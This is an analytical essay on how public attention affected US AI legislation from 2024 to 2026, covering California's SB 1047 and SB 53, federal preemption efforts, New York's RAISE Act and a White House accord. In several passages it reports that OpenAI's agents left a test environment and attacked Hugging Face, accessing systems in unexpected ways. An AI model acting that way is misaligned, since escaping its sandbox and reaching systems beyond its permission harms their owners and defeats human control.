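California's SB 1047 attracted far more attention than most state bills. It would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut their models down. The state's attorney general could have sued a company whose model caused a catastrophe. Musk, Hinton, Bengio and more than a hundred people from the film industry supported the bill. OpenAI, Google, Meta and former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi opposed it. The legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

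Newsom argued that the bill singled out the largest models although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was making important decisions or trivial ones. Supporters suspected that the industry had influenced him. He asked a group of academics to advise him on a replacement, and in June 2025 they recommended that companies disclose more about safety, report serious incidents and protect employees who raise concerns.

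State senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, put much of this into a new bill, SB 53. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report critical incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. It has no audit or shutdown requirement. Anthropic endorsed it before Newsom signed it.

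Three differences explain why Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 but signed SB 53 better than public concern does: SB 53 required less, experts he had chosen had recommended most of it, and the industry was no longer united against it. Pew's national polls found almost the same level of public concern before the veto and before the signing, so concern can't account for the different outcomes. Nobody seems to have counted the coverage of the two bills, but SB 53 attracted far fewer celebrities and much less of a fight.

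Attention may have had a slower effect. Newsom announced the advisory group in the same statement as the veto, which suggests he felt he had to offer the bill's supporters something. If the campaign for SB 1047 had been quieter, he might have vetoed the bill and done nothing else. This is plausible, but it depends on guessing what Newsom would have done.

There is stronger evidence that public attention influenced a narrower Californian law. Two weeks after signing SB 53, Newsom signed SB 243, which requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son had died by suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot, campaigned for it. SB 243 addresses the harm she described, whereas SB 53 could have been written without any particular accident in mind. But Newsom vetoed a stricter bill on children's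 chatbots the same day, so publicity about these deaths did not determine how strict the law would be.

### The fight over state laws

States write most American AI law. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) cites an industry count of 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 passed. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a tax and spending bill containing a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

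The margin of the vote exaggerates the opposition to the moratorium. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who had led the effort to keep it, voted to remove it after a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, collapsed. He had already lost and had nothing to gain from voting with the losing side. Blackburn was worried about protections for children and for musicians whose voices AI can imitate. Seventeen Republican governors had objected to losing their powers, but governors tend to object to that whatever the subject.

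Publicity does seem to have hurt the moratorium, though. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican congresswoman from Georgia, admitted that she had voted for the House bill without knowing the moratorium was in it, and said she would otherwise have voted against it. Steve Bannon and child-safety groups campaigned against the moratorium in June. The provision survived while few people had noticed it and failed a few weeks after many had, much as Schattschneider would have expected. It was enough for organised groups and other politicians to find out about it, even if the public as a whole was no more worried about AI.

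Supporters of preemption then tried other routes. In November 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that Republicans were circulating new wording. They failed to attach it to the annual defence bill. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and withheld some broadband money from states whose laws were "onerous". In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override some state laws. None of these measures is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) points out.

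Colorado weakened its AI rules between 2024 and 2026, even though public attention to AI grew considerably. The state had passed a law against discrimination by AI systems in 2024. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over it, and on 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a replacement that mainly requires companies to notify people. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the new law removed important safety and testing requirements. In Connecticut, by contrast, the governor signed a broad AI law that spring, although a technology trade group had asked him to veto it.

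### A bill older than the attack

The main bill on frontier AI in Congress comes from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. They introduced it as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face. They appear to have named the attack when they introduced the bill, so a reader could easily conclude that the attack led to it.

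But Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) had described their draft on 4 June, more than five weeks before the attack. The attack gave them a topical argument for something they had already written. The bill covers developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Specialists had settled on that threshold years before most voters had heard of an AI agent, and President Biden used it in an executive order in October 2023, as did California in both SB 1047 and SB 53.

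The bill's later changes are better evidence that events mattered. The July version would have stopped states from putting new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that instead made the federal rules a minimum that states could exceed. If the federal law gave companies 15 days to report an incident and a state later passed a law that gave them three, the July version would probably override the state's stricter deadline, but the November outline would let it stand.

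Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, relay a *Politico* report that Trahan also wants to expand incident reporting and to require disclosure and audits when companies use AI to build new AI with little human involvement. The floor probably results from the Democrats winning the House, since Trahan no longer needed to offer Republicans as much. The rules on AI that builds AI may be partly a response to Amodei and other insiders, who had warned about it in September. By the end of November, Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and the bill had not become law.

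State politicians of both parties want to keep their powers. PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* reports that on 22 November the National Governors Association asked Congress to handle national and international risks and leave states room to protect consumers, workers and children. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, on the proposed three-year limit on state laws: "Three years is a lifetime in AI." Matt Schruers, who runs the trade group that opposed Connecticut's law, replied that conflicting state rules would be hardest on small companies. His point has some force for laws on chatbots or hiring software, which affect thousands of businesses, but less for the FRONTIER Act, since hardly any small company can afford to train a model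 large enough to be covered.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act became famous after the legislature passed it in June 2025. Alex Bores and his Senate co-sponsor had introduced the bill early that year, and the super PAC Leading the Future announced its campaign against Bores in November. The publicity came too late to affect the vote, but it could have affected Governor Kathy Hochul, who had until the end of the year to decide whether to sign the bill.

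Hochul signed the Act in December, a few days after Trump's order against state AI laws, but only after the legislature's leaders had agreed to amend it. The version the legislature had passed would have banned companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The amendments dropped the ban, cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, and brought most of the text close to California's SB 53. They kept a requirement to report serious incidents within 72 hours, which is stricter than California's usual 15 days. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

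Hochul said she was building on California's framework while the federal government lagged behind. The law's text fits her explanation, because a governor responding mainly to public alarm would have had little reason to replace so much of the bill with California's wording. She also gave companies something close to the consistent rules they had asked for. Public attention may have made it harder for her to veto the bill outright, but the negotiated law was weaker than the bill the legislature had passed before most New Yorkers had heard of it.

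Illinois' SB 315 became law in July 2026, the month of the Hugging Face attack, but lawmakers had probably voted on it before any agent left OpenAI's test environment. The Illinois legislature normally finishes its main session at the end of May, and the governor then has weeks to consider each bill. News of the attack might have made the governor more willing to sign, but it probably did not affect the bill's text.

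Fiefia's experience in Utah shows how easily such bills fail. Like the laws in California and New York, his proposal called for published safety plans, incident reports and protection for employees who speak up. He withdrew it early in 2026 and plans to bring it back in the coming session. If it passes, supporters will probably credit the events of the summer. They may be right, because nearly the same bill would have been withdrawn before the attack and passed after it in the same state, but the legislators and the amount of pressure from Washington may also have changed.

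### Washington after the summer of 2026

The federal government responded to the summer's incidents with inquiries, task forces and a voluntary agreement. Reuters reported on 30 September that an FTC official had confirmed an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. According to Axios, however, that investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack.

On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies (Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's company) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Trump called it morally binding, but nobody can enforce it. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety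 Promises* reported that the White House was considering giving it legal force.

The Accord is the clearest case of events changing what a government did, though not what it required. When officials met the companies again on 3 December, the companies agreed to announce controls to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Accessing systems in unexpected ways is a fair description of what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face. At the signing, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta spoke about the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended.

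The form of the agreement was not new. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, most of the same companies had voluntarily promised to write safety frameworks. The White House and the companies also had a reason to want a visible agreement in September, because an election was five weeks away and a voluntary accord would let them respond to voters without involving Congress. There is no direct evidence that this motivated them. If it did, the motive would be an effect of public attention, though perhaps not the one campaigners hoped for.

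The companies agreed to set up internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They said only that they "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by the same day. Outsiders will be able to check whether a company has hired an auditor, but they won't know what the auditor found unless someone publishes the results.

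Trump refused to go further. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech news report, says that he does not share the fear that AI could escape human control and maintains that nobody can slow its development. On 4 October he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026) reports that the force will consult consumers, religious organisations and AI companies. Trump described its main purpose as keeping America ahead.

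On 5 November the Justice Department added its own task force. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes its targets as foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters who might compromise or misuse American AI. None of these was involved in the summer's biggest incident, in which an American company lost control of its own agents. The incident may have prompted the task force, but since the task force would not have prevented it, the choice of targets reflects the government's existing priorities.

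### Did the election give Congress a mandate?

The Democrats won both chambers on 3 November, and several of them said voters had told them to act on AI. Greg Casar, quoted by Miller and colleagues, called the results an "early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake". Lau and colleagues also think voters appear to have given lawmakers a mandate, citing the exit poll in which more than half of respondents said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their vote.

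Polls that made people choose between issues suggest otherwise. The Cato Institute cites an October poll by *The New York Times* and Siena in which fewer than 1 per cent of voters named AI and data centres as the most important issue in their vote for Congress, and a Gallup poll in which they ranked tenth out of 11 issues, ahead of only climate change. Cato opposes heavy regulation and has a reason to stress these figures, but they are consistent with Cygnal's. Public attention could still influence policy without a real mandate, because new committee chairs may act on a mistaken belief that AI helped them win.

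The new Congress has not passed anything yet because it doesn't meet until January 2027. In November, more than two dozen House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write bills and advise Congress when AI systems malfunction. Bernie Sanders and Casar have proposed an Artificial Superintelligence Ban Act, which would also halt AI development more generally until the country has safety rules. Some Democratic leaders had considered a special House committee on AI, but Lau and colleagues report that incoming committee chairs were lobbying against it to protect their own jurisdictions. When an issue becomes popular, more politicians want to control it, which can slow a bill down even if they all care about the issue.

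Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, where the Democrats will have 56, and Trump could veto a strict federal law even if it passed. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which is 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everybody votes. With at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, the Democrats would need up to 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. Voters were able to pass binding restrictions on data centres themselves in November, but Americans cannot vote directly on a federal law on testing AI models.

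The table compares the episodes. Its last column is a judgement based on the order of events, what the participants said and how closely each measure matches what people were worried about.

| Episode | Rise in attention | Policy result | Binding? | Evidence that attention mattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 2023 | Scientists' and executives' warnings, March to May 2023 | Bletchley summit and AI Safety Institute | No | Fairly good for the warnings, weak for public opinion |
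| EU AI Act | The same warnings, two years after the proposal | Act passed in 2024 | Yes | None for the Act itself, some for its rules on general-purpose models |
| California, 2024–25 | Very high for SB 1047, apparently lower for SB 53 | Veto, then a weaker law | SB 53 is | Weak |
| Preemption, 2025–26 | Campaign against the moratorium, June 2025 | Moratorium removed and no federal statute since | State laws remain in force | Fairly good for the Senate vote, mixed afterwards |
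| New York | Mostly after the legislature's vote | RAISE Act, weakened before it took effect | Yes, from 2027 | Weak |
| Illinois, 2026 | Hugging Face attack, probably after the legislature's vote | SB 315 | Yes | Very weak |
| Washington, 2026 | Hugging Face attack in July, insiders' warnings in September | White House Accord, task forces and unpassed bills | No | Good for the attack's influence on the Accord, weak for public opinion |
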